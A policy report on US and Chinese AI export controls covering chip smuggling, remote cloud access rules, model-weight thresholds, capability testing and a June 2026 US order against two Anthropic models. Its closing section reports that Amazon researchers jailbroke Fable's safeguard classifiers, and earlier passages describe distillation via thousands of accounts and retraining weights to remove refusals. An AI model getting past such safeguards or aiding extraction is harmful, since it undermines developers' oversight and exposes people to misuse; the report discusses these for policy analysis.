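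Epoch compared its figures with two earlier estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Aqib Zakaria made the other for ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
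| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in computing power but only 23% higher in number of chips. The rest of the difference arises because Epoch thinks a larger share of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s. The rough agreement among the three estimates is weak independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed the CNAS method for its resale route. None of the three counts chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

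### Inspectors and money

According to Epoch, dealers can resell smuggled chips for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At that markup, $2.5 billion worth of servers would bring in $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion above the manufacturer's price. A CyberScoop opinion piece by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) puts total federal spending on export-control enforcement in 2025 at $122 million. Enforcement spending doesn't need to match the smugglers' revenue, since one conviction can deter many others and the most serious charge against Liaw carries up to 20 years in prison. Even so, smugglers can use their profits to pay for many replica servers.

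Congress has since given BIS an extra $44 million and provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The officers can visit buyers, and a post in Taiwan makes sense because Supermicro's servers passed through there. For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which would roughly double the workforce.

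More visits would help only if officers were harder to fool. The December 2025 visit to the Southeast Asian buyer presumably counts as one end-use check, just like a visit in which the officer sees every machine running. BIS's count of its checks after shipment is therefore a poor measure of how many chips were where they should have been. BIS did have at least some concern about this buyer, though. According to Epoch, it put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company long before the indictment became public.

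U.S. law also makes it easy for smugglers to buy chips inside the country. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) points out that Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy advanced chips freely and break the law only when they export them. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a Tampa realty company as a front, and that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips went to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments. In another case, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

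### Would stricter licensing have helped?

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, neither Supermicro nor the defendants had a license to export the servers to China. The scheme depended on not applying for one. Every diversion case in Epoch's list went through a middleman, and a licensing officer who refuses every application for China never sees an order from a company in Southeast Asia. Most of the smuggled chips would have reached China however strictly BIS had reviewed license applications, so the smuggling figures are a poor argument for or against any particular decision on Nvidia's H200 applications.

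A license requirement for the middleman's country might have made a difference. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at the Southeast Asian buyer, "Let us run fast before May 13!" New export restrictions were due to take effect on that date in 2025, presumably under the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS then decided not to enforce. If the text is genuine, Liaw seems to have expected a government license to be harder to get around than Supermicro's audits. License reviewers would at least have seen an obscure company's orders grow into the billions, and could have asked where it was running the machines.

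However, the buyer could have given BIS the same false documents, and BIS rarely checks foreign parties before shipment. A broader license requirement would also have sent many legitimate sales to BIS when it was already struggling with its caseload. The requirement would have been worth the delay only if BIS had done far more checks abroad.

Decisions on China licenses can still affect smuggling by changing demand for smuggled chips. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion in AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while the H20 needed a license that nobody could get. Epoch thinks the H20 restriction gave smugglers a stronger incentive. The restriction probably didn't cause all of that trade, because the chip most in demand was the B200, which is far more powerful than the H20 and had never been legal to sell to China without a license. Approving more H200s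 might also take some business away from smugglers, but Epoch estimates that B200s and B300s made up roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025, and both are too powerful to qualify for case-by-case review under the January rule.

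## Renting controlled chips through the cloud

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, because renting them required no smuggling. A company in Shanghai could send its code and data to a data center in Malaysia or Japan, train a model on chips it could not have imported, and download it. BIS first restricted the chips in October 2022 and took four years to write a rule for renting them.

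### Why renting was legal

Export rules apply to goods, software and technology that cross a border or change hands abroad. A chip rented through the cloud stays where it is. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The opinion did little harm in 2009, when the cloud industry was small and nobody was using it to train large AI models.

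Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiary in a third country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore buy an H100 only from a licensed seller, but it could rent one from a Malaysian company. BIS restated the 2023 requirement in May 2026 because some exporters thought it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation after the H100) through such subsidiaries without licenses.

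The known rentals vary widely in size. In 2024 Reuters found that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account to use A100s and H100s. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, in servers that an Indonesian telecom company had bought for about $100 million. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using much of the capacity of about 15,000 Blackwell chips run by Datasection, a Japanese company.

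When BIS announced its new rule, it didn't say how much computing power restricted users were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Without that figure, it will be hard to tell whether the rule worked.

### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary ban or restrict foreign accounts in cases tied to malicious hacking. But it would not have required a license for ordinary rentals or covered a Malaysian or Japanese company renting out its own Nvidia chips. Commerce had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one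 of the two executive orders behind it.

The AI Diffusion Rule, issued that same month, addressed the problem by controlling the finished model. A cloud company that trained a controlled model for a foreign customer could be aiding a violation if the customer then exported the model without a license. The rule advised cloud companies to ask customers about their plans and apply for a license if necessary, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025). BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025 BIS warned that training a model for a Chinese customer could require a license if the provider knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

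BIS put customer identification into practice with its January 2026 policy on the H200, which requires license applicants to list their intended cloud customers from China and certain other places. The requirement applies only to license applicants, so a data center that didn't need a license to buy its chips doesn't have to file a list.

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. Republicans cast all the votes against it, and the bill authorizes no new money, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). BIS would therefore have to police a new kind of transaction with its existing staff.

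In *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), FDD Action was still urging passage in late June. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the House bill as pending in the Senate Banking Committee, which also has a companion bill from December 2025. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation in the next Congress.

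### How the November rule works

BIS could not easily require licenses for rentals after telling the industry for 17 years that renting was outside its regulations. The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, controls the chips instead. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

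Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to Tencent. Those 1,000 chips supply about 15.8 million TPP, so the seller needs a license. The requirement seems to cover the whole order, including the chips for Japanese customers, because it applies to chips used in that data center, not only those Tencent uses. If Tencent took 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, the seller wouldn't need a license on this ground. Operators therefore have a reason to put their Chinese customers in a separate building, and Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider doing so.

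The license requirement can also arise after delivery. If the Japanese company starts with only local customers and signs up Tencent a year later, that change of use needs a license, even if someone else has bought the chips in the meantime. Building American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule, although foreign goods with a small share of American content are often exempt from export controls.

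Without the provision on later changes, an operator could have waited until the chips arrived before signing its Chinese customers. But a new rental contract produces no shipment and no customs record, so BIS will often depend on the operator to report itself.

Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. At BIS's recent pace, a data center could apply on the first day and still not have a license by the deadline.

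Recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which choose the product or video a user sees next, are exempt, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption lets a Chinese company such as ByteDance or Alibaba serve its foreign users from foreign data centers, and blocking that would do little for American security. But the same chips can train a language model when few people are using the service. An operator can see how heavily a customer is using the chips but usually can't tell from that what the customer is computing, so it would need either close technical monitoring or a good deal of trust in the customer.

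### Five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The requirement addresses a weakness in the smuggling cases, where reviewers never saw an order because chips could be sent to the supposed buyer's country without a license.

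Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes the rule for giving no country-by-country evidence for its choice. The smuggling cases provide some evidence for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Brazil hasn't featured in the main cases, so BIS owes Brazil more of an explanation. Japan is not on the list despite the Datasection report, which makes sense if the list is about smuggling, because Tencent could use those chips without anyone smuggling them.

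Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, provided the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption has a security rationale, because the US government can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. A local competitor in Johor may have to wait months for BIS to approve its chips, while an American company there can install the same chips at once. The American company still needs a license if it will serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

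### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. An operator can therefore use 757 H100s for Chinese customers without a license, and the 758th takes it over the limit. The number falls for newer chips:

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Most chips allowed without a license |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
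| B200 | about 36,000 | 333 |

The threshold would have caught the large rentals. INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven or eight times the limit, and even half of Datasection's chips would be more than 20 times the limit. Shenzhen University's $28,000 account would fall far below it unless the data center had many other Chinese customers, because the limit applies to the site's total supply to such companies.

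It is harder to say whether a limit of 757 H100s is low enough. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. At that rate, 757 H100s would take about five months to train V3. But V3 dates from the end of 2024, and a company trying to match today's best models would want far more computing power. So the threshold keeps a Chinese company from training a leading model at one site, but still allows it to train a good model and run many smaller experiments.

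TPP also doesn't measure memory speed, the same omission that made the H20 useful to Chinese buyers. An H200 counts the same as an H100 but reads its memory 43% faster, so an operator running trained models for Chinese customers can get more out of the same allowance by choosing H200s.

### What could still get through

A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s at each of ten sites, for a total of 7,500, and stay under the limit at every site. BIS anticipated this by adding together the chips in "linked" data centers, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That should stop anyone from spreading one training run across several sites, because the connection needed for training would make the sites linked.

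But much AI work doesn't require connected sites. A company can answer its users' questions at one site, test variants of a model at another, and generate training data at a third. It could also rent from ten unrelated cloud providers, none of which knows about the others. If the company copies files between the sites itself, it's unclear whether they would count as linked, or how any of the providers would find out.

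The ownership test leaves another opening because it depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A Singapore company in which Chinese investors hold 40% may pass, and a Chinese founder could move the company's headquarters to Singapore while keeping the engineers in Beijing. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage of the rule that requires due diligence on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the restricted countries. An operator therefore has to look for minority stakes, but it may not need a license if it finds one.

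BIS used a numerical test in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more by listed parties. Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). A percentage is easier to apply than a headquarters test, but it is also easier to avoid, because an investor can keep its stake at 49%.

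The controls also depend on what the exporter knows. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a seller can't avoid liability by deliberately not finding out. But an honest seller may still know very little about the final user. Nvidia sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, which may rent to a reseller, and the reseller may be the only one that deals with the Chinese customer. The Supermicro indictment describes people inventing an end user for physical servers, which an inspector can go and see, and inventing a cloud customer takes less work.

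The rule appears not to cover chips in the United States, such as those in a Virginia data center, because they have not been exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. A Chinese company that loses its Malaysian supplier might therefore look for an American one. The U.S. government can monitor American cloud companies more easily, which reduces the danger, but the customer would get the same computing power. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control such rentals, because it covers the use of chips as well as their movement.

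### The industry's objections

Companies have until January 19, 2027, to comment, so most of the formal objections are still to come. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be the main issues. Other objections may resemble those made to the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that chip and AI executives said the rule would stymie development. Ken Glueck of Oracle, a large cloud company, argued that it would hand much of the world's chip market to China.

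Operators with thousands of small accounts can fairly complain about the cost of investigating customers, since small rentals can add up to 12,000,000 TPP. The complaint is less persuasive for large rentals. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year. A cloud company should know who is behind a contract of that size, at least to make sure it gets paid.

A better argument against the rule is that renting is safer than selling, because an operator can cut a customer off. It is odd to consider applications to ship chips to China on their merits while trying to stop Chinese companies from using the same chips in Japan. That comparison doesn't apply to Blackwell chips, which are too powerful to qualify for case-by-case review and were a large part of what Chinese companies were renting. For H200s, a license that allowed rental in return for usage logs and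 a right to inspect them would probably be safer than one that allowed shipment to China.

China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If Beijing follows through, individual licenses could be used as leverage in negotiations, as the H20 was in 2025.

### Who wrote the rule and who will apply it

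BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's staff for security policy. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Agencies don't normally announce that others wrote their regulations, so BIS may have been distancing itself from a policy it disliked, or the White House may have wanted to show that it had taken over.

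The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, and Dille (2026) calls it the first policy response to that scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. The scandal can't have been the only reason, because Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already reported that officials might share a draft with industry as early as September. More likely, the scandal made further delay too damaging for a department already accused of holding up restrictions on suspected diverters.

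The Treasury and the National Security Council could write the rule, but they have no regular role in deciding applications under it. Under Secretary Kessler, who reportedly has a veto over nearly every license, will therefore have more say over which rentals continue than the people who wrote the rule. If he disagrees with them, he can approve applications generously or leave them undecided past February 17, without changing the rule.

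## Export controls on model weights in the United States and China

Controls on chips and rentals can make it harder for a Chinese company to train a powerful model, but a government worried about the finished model can also require a license to transfer its weights. The United States wrote a general license requirement for weights in January 2025, but BIS never enforced it. China proposed one in October 2026 and already makes companies register exports of weights.

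### The American rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was mostly about chips, but it also created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions or multiplications). A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter (a number in the weights) for each token (a word fragment) of training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations. BIS set its limit about 30 times higher. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, reaching 10^26 takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million at $2 an hour, which few developers could afford in early 2025.

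The license requirement applied worldwide, but companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries could generally receive controlled weights without an individual license. The rule also excluded open-weight models. US export regulations don't usually cover published software, an exception that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes.

BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. There is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But the exemption made the American control depend on what developers elsewhere published, so a capable enough Chinese open-weight model could have removed the license requirement for an American company's closed weights.

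BIS dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Industry and US partners and allies had protested, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS said the rule "stifled American innovation". Most of the public argument was about chips, so BIS probably dropped the weights control because it was part of the same rule.

BIS deleted 4E091 in November 2026, but it can still restrict transfers of model weights to particular buyers or for particular uses, because handing over weights is "probably a technology release", according to Harvard Law Review. However, developers have no general rule for determining in advance which models need a license. Commerce acted against two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026 and seems to have treated the models themselves as the controlled item, which would be a first, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department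 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

### China's draft and its registration duty

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalog of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a license for the other 26. The prohibited group includes models trained on what the government classes as core national data.

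According to the journalist 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model would need a license if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or its capability ranked in the world's top ten. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, gives the same three tests. Models trained on "important" data, a category below core data, would need a license whatever their size.

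The tests cover different models. Training a model that has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them on each token takes 9 × 10^24 operations for 30 trillion tokens. That is less than a tenth of the computation limit, but the model meets the parameter test. A model that uses all of its 200 billion parameters on each of 100 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it meets the computation test with only a tenth of the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the parameter limit but ranks in the top ten, according to 荣.

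However, the draft does not cover technology already in the public domain, and anyone can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, by contrast, has more than 2 trillion parameters and remains closed.

Under the Chinese draft, installing a restricted model on servers overseas counts as an export, but serving foreign customers through an app or a programming interface doesn't. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained the difference to Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. A company can get an automatic license to put the model in its own cloud abroad or to publish the weights, and the spokesperson promised that such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company filed.

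| | US rule, January 2025 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size or capability test | More than 10^26 training operations | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or world top ten |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Not covered |
| New open-weight release | Not covered | Automatic license |
| Easier terms | Companies from the US and 18 allies | The developer's own cloud abroad, joint research and some other uses |
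| Status | Never enforced, deleted in November 2026 | Draft, with registration in force |

China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), requires exporters to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. They must name the recipient, the country, the use and the expected value. The requirement began on the day it was announced and lasts until the revised catalog takes effect. The ministry can extend it to other situations by notice, which gives the ministry some of the flexibility that BIS gets from is-informed letters.

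The provision on foreign control fits Manus, an AI agent company that started in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for at least $2 billion, and the Chinese government blocked the deal in April 2026. A control on exported files would not have applied to a company that moved its staff and know-how abroad. The case suggests that Beijing is at least as worried about losing its AI companies as about dangerous models spreading, although the proposed ban on exporting AI that writes and mutates malware is clearly a security measure.

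DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Both then released models openly and licensed them for use overseas. The process took less than a week from announcement to release, which is very fast by BIS's standards. But the Chinese government wanted to present both companies as examples, so their cases are weak evidence of how it would treat a contested application.

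Companies also helped shape the draft. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that officials had kept adjusting the AI entries and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. Such consultation is normal, and the ministries also took public comments until November 15. But outsiders can't compare the earlier drafts, so they can't tell whether a company persuaded officials to change a limit to suit its own model. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalog yet.

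### Why a fixed number misses more each year

The United States and China both set the limit at 10^26 operations of training computation. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier. The company disclosed this in December, when its chief science officer published internal data on its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Training often took "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, according to a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN adds that the figure includes the later stages of training.

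"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the limit would still cover the largest models but miss many of those just behind them. That would be a serious gap, because a model can be dangerous without being its developer's best.

The gap grows because developers keep getting the same ability from less computation. They improve model design, choose better training text, and add reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that once needed 10^26 operations needs 10^26 / g^t after t years. The table uses two assumed values of g.

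| Year | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 2028 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the slower rate, by 2028 a developer could match the weakest model covered in 2025 using about as much computation as DeepSeek used for V3. The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations may still rise because chips are getting cheaper. A fixed limit can therefore cover more models each year while also missing more models with the capabilities that worried officials when they set it.

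Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has argued for a lower threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported a California AI safety law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, outside regulation. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic's willingness to accept that effect makes the proposal more credible, though it can afford compliance staff more easily than a startup.

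Lowering the computation limit tenfold offsets about two years of efficiency gains if efficiency triples annually, but only about 15 months if it rises sixfold. A rule could instead lower the limit automatically each year, but it would need a trusted estimate of the efficiency gain. China's commerce ministry has also promised to adjust its list, but says it will do this by removing outdated technologies, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). That makes sense for a country protecting a technical lead, but to contain a dangerous ability, the ministry would have to lower the computation limit.

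Computation still has the big advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when no model exists to test. An inspector can also look for the chips and electricity that a large run needs. But IT之家 notes that the leading developers usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, so a licensor would need the power to demand the records. How many of Anthropic's models fell below 10^26 became known only because Anthropic disclosed it.

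### What a capability test would need

A capability test would measure what a model lets people do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons in which novices simulate the key steps of an attack with and without the model, to see how much it raises their success rate.

If 10 of 100 people succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points. With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would include zero. A licensor would therefore need many participants, a pass mark set in advance, and a rule for unclear results, because a developer will read a wide interval as proof of safety and a cautious official will read it as proof of danger.

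The test also has to bring out the model's full ability. A model may refuse a dangerous request because its developer trained it to, but someone who holds the weights can retrain it to comply. Before deciding whether to license a transfer of weights, officials should test a version without those refusals and have skilled people try to get the most out of it with extra tools. They would also have to retest later, since better tools can make an old model more capable.

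China's draft includes something close to a capability test for AI agents. One trigger is an agent that can split a task into at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the steps. If the steps are independent and the agent can't retry, 90% success on each gives only a 12% chance of completing all 20. The result would also depend heavily on the tasks used. An agent that books trips could meet the standard while one that attacks computer networks fails it, even though the second might be far more dangerous.

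The top-ten test can't go out of date the way a fixed number does, but it always covers ten models, whether twenty are dangerous or none are. A model could also drop out of the top ten a few months after release without having become any safer. Officials would also need to choose a ranking. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has even steps, as the Celsius scale does. A five-point gain on a benchmark may be trivial in one part of the scale and enormous in another. This is a stronger objection to a single overall score than to a test of one specific harm, because officials can decide how many novices succeeding at a harmful task is too many without measuring general intelligence.

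Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss avoids part of the efficiency problem, because better methods lower it even if computation stays the same. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn much of their coding and scientific problem-solving. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

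Whichever test officials choose, they will need to see evidence that developers don't want to publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. A refused applicant's competitors would have to do the same with a license decision.

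### Theft and distillation

Model weights are easier to smuggle into China than 2,000 servers, which have to be physically moved. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Theft is also harder to notice, because the original stays where it was. A developer can't detect it by counting its own copies, the way Nvidia could find the gap at Megaspeed by counting chips.

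Weights have already leaked from approved recipients. In February 2023 Meta began granting researchers access to its LLaMA model case by case, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer leaked a model from the French developer Mistral. There seems to be little public evidence that anyone stole a leading developer's best model in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that no theft occurred, because a spy who obtained a model would have every reason to keep it secret.

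Distillation does not require a model's weights. A company sends another developer's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models this way. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in attributing their progress to copying, but it can also see its customers' traffic, which outsiders can't. These warnings are therefore better evidence that the laboratories queried its models than of how much they gained.

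Suppose a company opens 20,000 accounts and asks 700 questions from each. No single account stands out, but together they collect 14 million answers, or about 18 billion tokens at 1,300 tokens per answer. Training a model the size of V3 on them takes about 4 × 10^21 operations, or one 25,000th of the computation limit. The company needs a good model to start from, and the copy will probably be weaker than the original on subjects the questions didn't cover. Even so, distillation can spread an expensive ability at little extra cost, and a rule based on the number of training operations would be unlikely to cover it.

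A license for exporting weights does not control the answers a model sends abroad, because the weights themselves are not exported. China's draft excludes ordinary access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and the US control, 4E091, covered only weights. Licensing officers couldn't review every user. The provider is in a better position to act because it can look for accounts that send coordinated questions and close them.

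### Whether to include open-weight models

Legal publication of model weights is the largest gap in both countries' controls. Under the American rule, a developer that could not get a license to send weights to one foreign bank could have published them, making them available to the bank and everyone else. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states in its summary, "Once model weights are published, developers lose control." Most companies wouldn't publish a model they sell, but a company that makes its money from other products or services might.

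The main argument for an exemption is that blocking a release protects nobody if a similar model is already public. Developers around the world have been turning to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative to American ones, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global*. If the United States blocked an open-weight model no better than DeepSeek's, foreign users would download DeepSeek's instead. American developers would lose influence, and the danger would be the same. This argument is strong for ordinary models, but it fails for the first model that gives users a new dangerous ability.

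Open weights also help people study risks. 玉渊谭天 argues that training a top model may take tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so publication lets small research teams and governments reproduce faults and build safety tools. That is true, and a government that can't train its own frontier model has good reason to value open weights. But a developer could give many of these researchers supervised access without also giving the weights to criminals. The account also speaks for a country whose companies have gained customers through open releases, so its conclusion is unsurprising.

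Full exemption made more sense when open-weight models were far behind. If one of them now ranks in the world's top ten, officials can't assume that published models are harmless. A narrower rule would require permission to publish only if a model passed a threshold for a specific dangerous ability and added substantially to what people could already download. Most open releases would need no license. Officials would have to review models before publication and decide quickly, because a model may be obsolete after a year's delay.

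A release in one country would weaken the case for refusing one in any other. If an American agency refused to let a developer publish a model and a Chinese developer then published an equally capable one, the American developer could fairly ask for permission to publish too. China's automatic license makes such a release likely, unless its government decides to treat the most dangerous releases differently.

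The White House also started with an exemption, leaving American open-weight models out of its August 2026 framework for voluntary pre-release testing, though models with a breakthrough in capability could face testing later, according to 新华社's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). About a week later, IT之家's *消息称美国 AI 网络安全审查机制未来很可能会覆盖前沿开源模型* (2026) cited Wired's sources as saying that the government would "almost certainly" extend the review to frontier open-weight models within months.

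## The 2026 US order against two Anthropic models and the review of new releases

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no general rule for AI models in force, but it could impose a license requirement on a single company by letter. It sent Anthropic such a letter on June 12, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had never before used export licensing to stop people from using an AI model. It withdrew the requirement after 18 days, but by then it had also asked OpenAI to hold back a new model and was designing a review for later models.

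### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Fable 5, the public version, strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block an answer when a request looks dangerous). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defensive work.

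On Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't describe the threat. Anthropic kept them running. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

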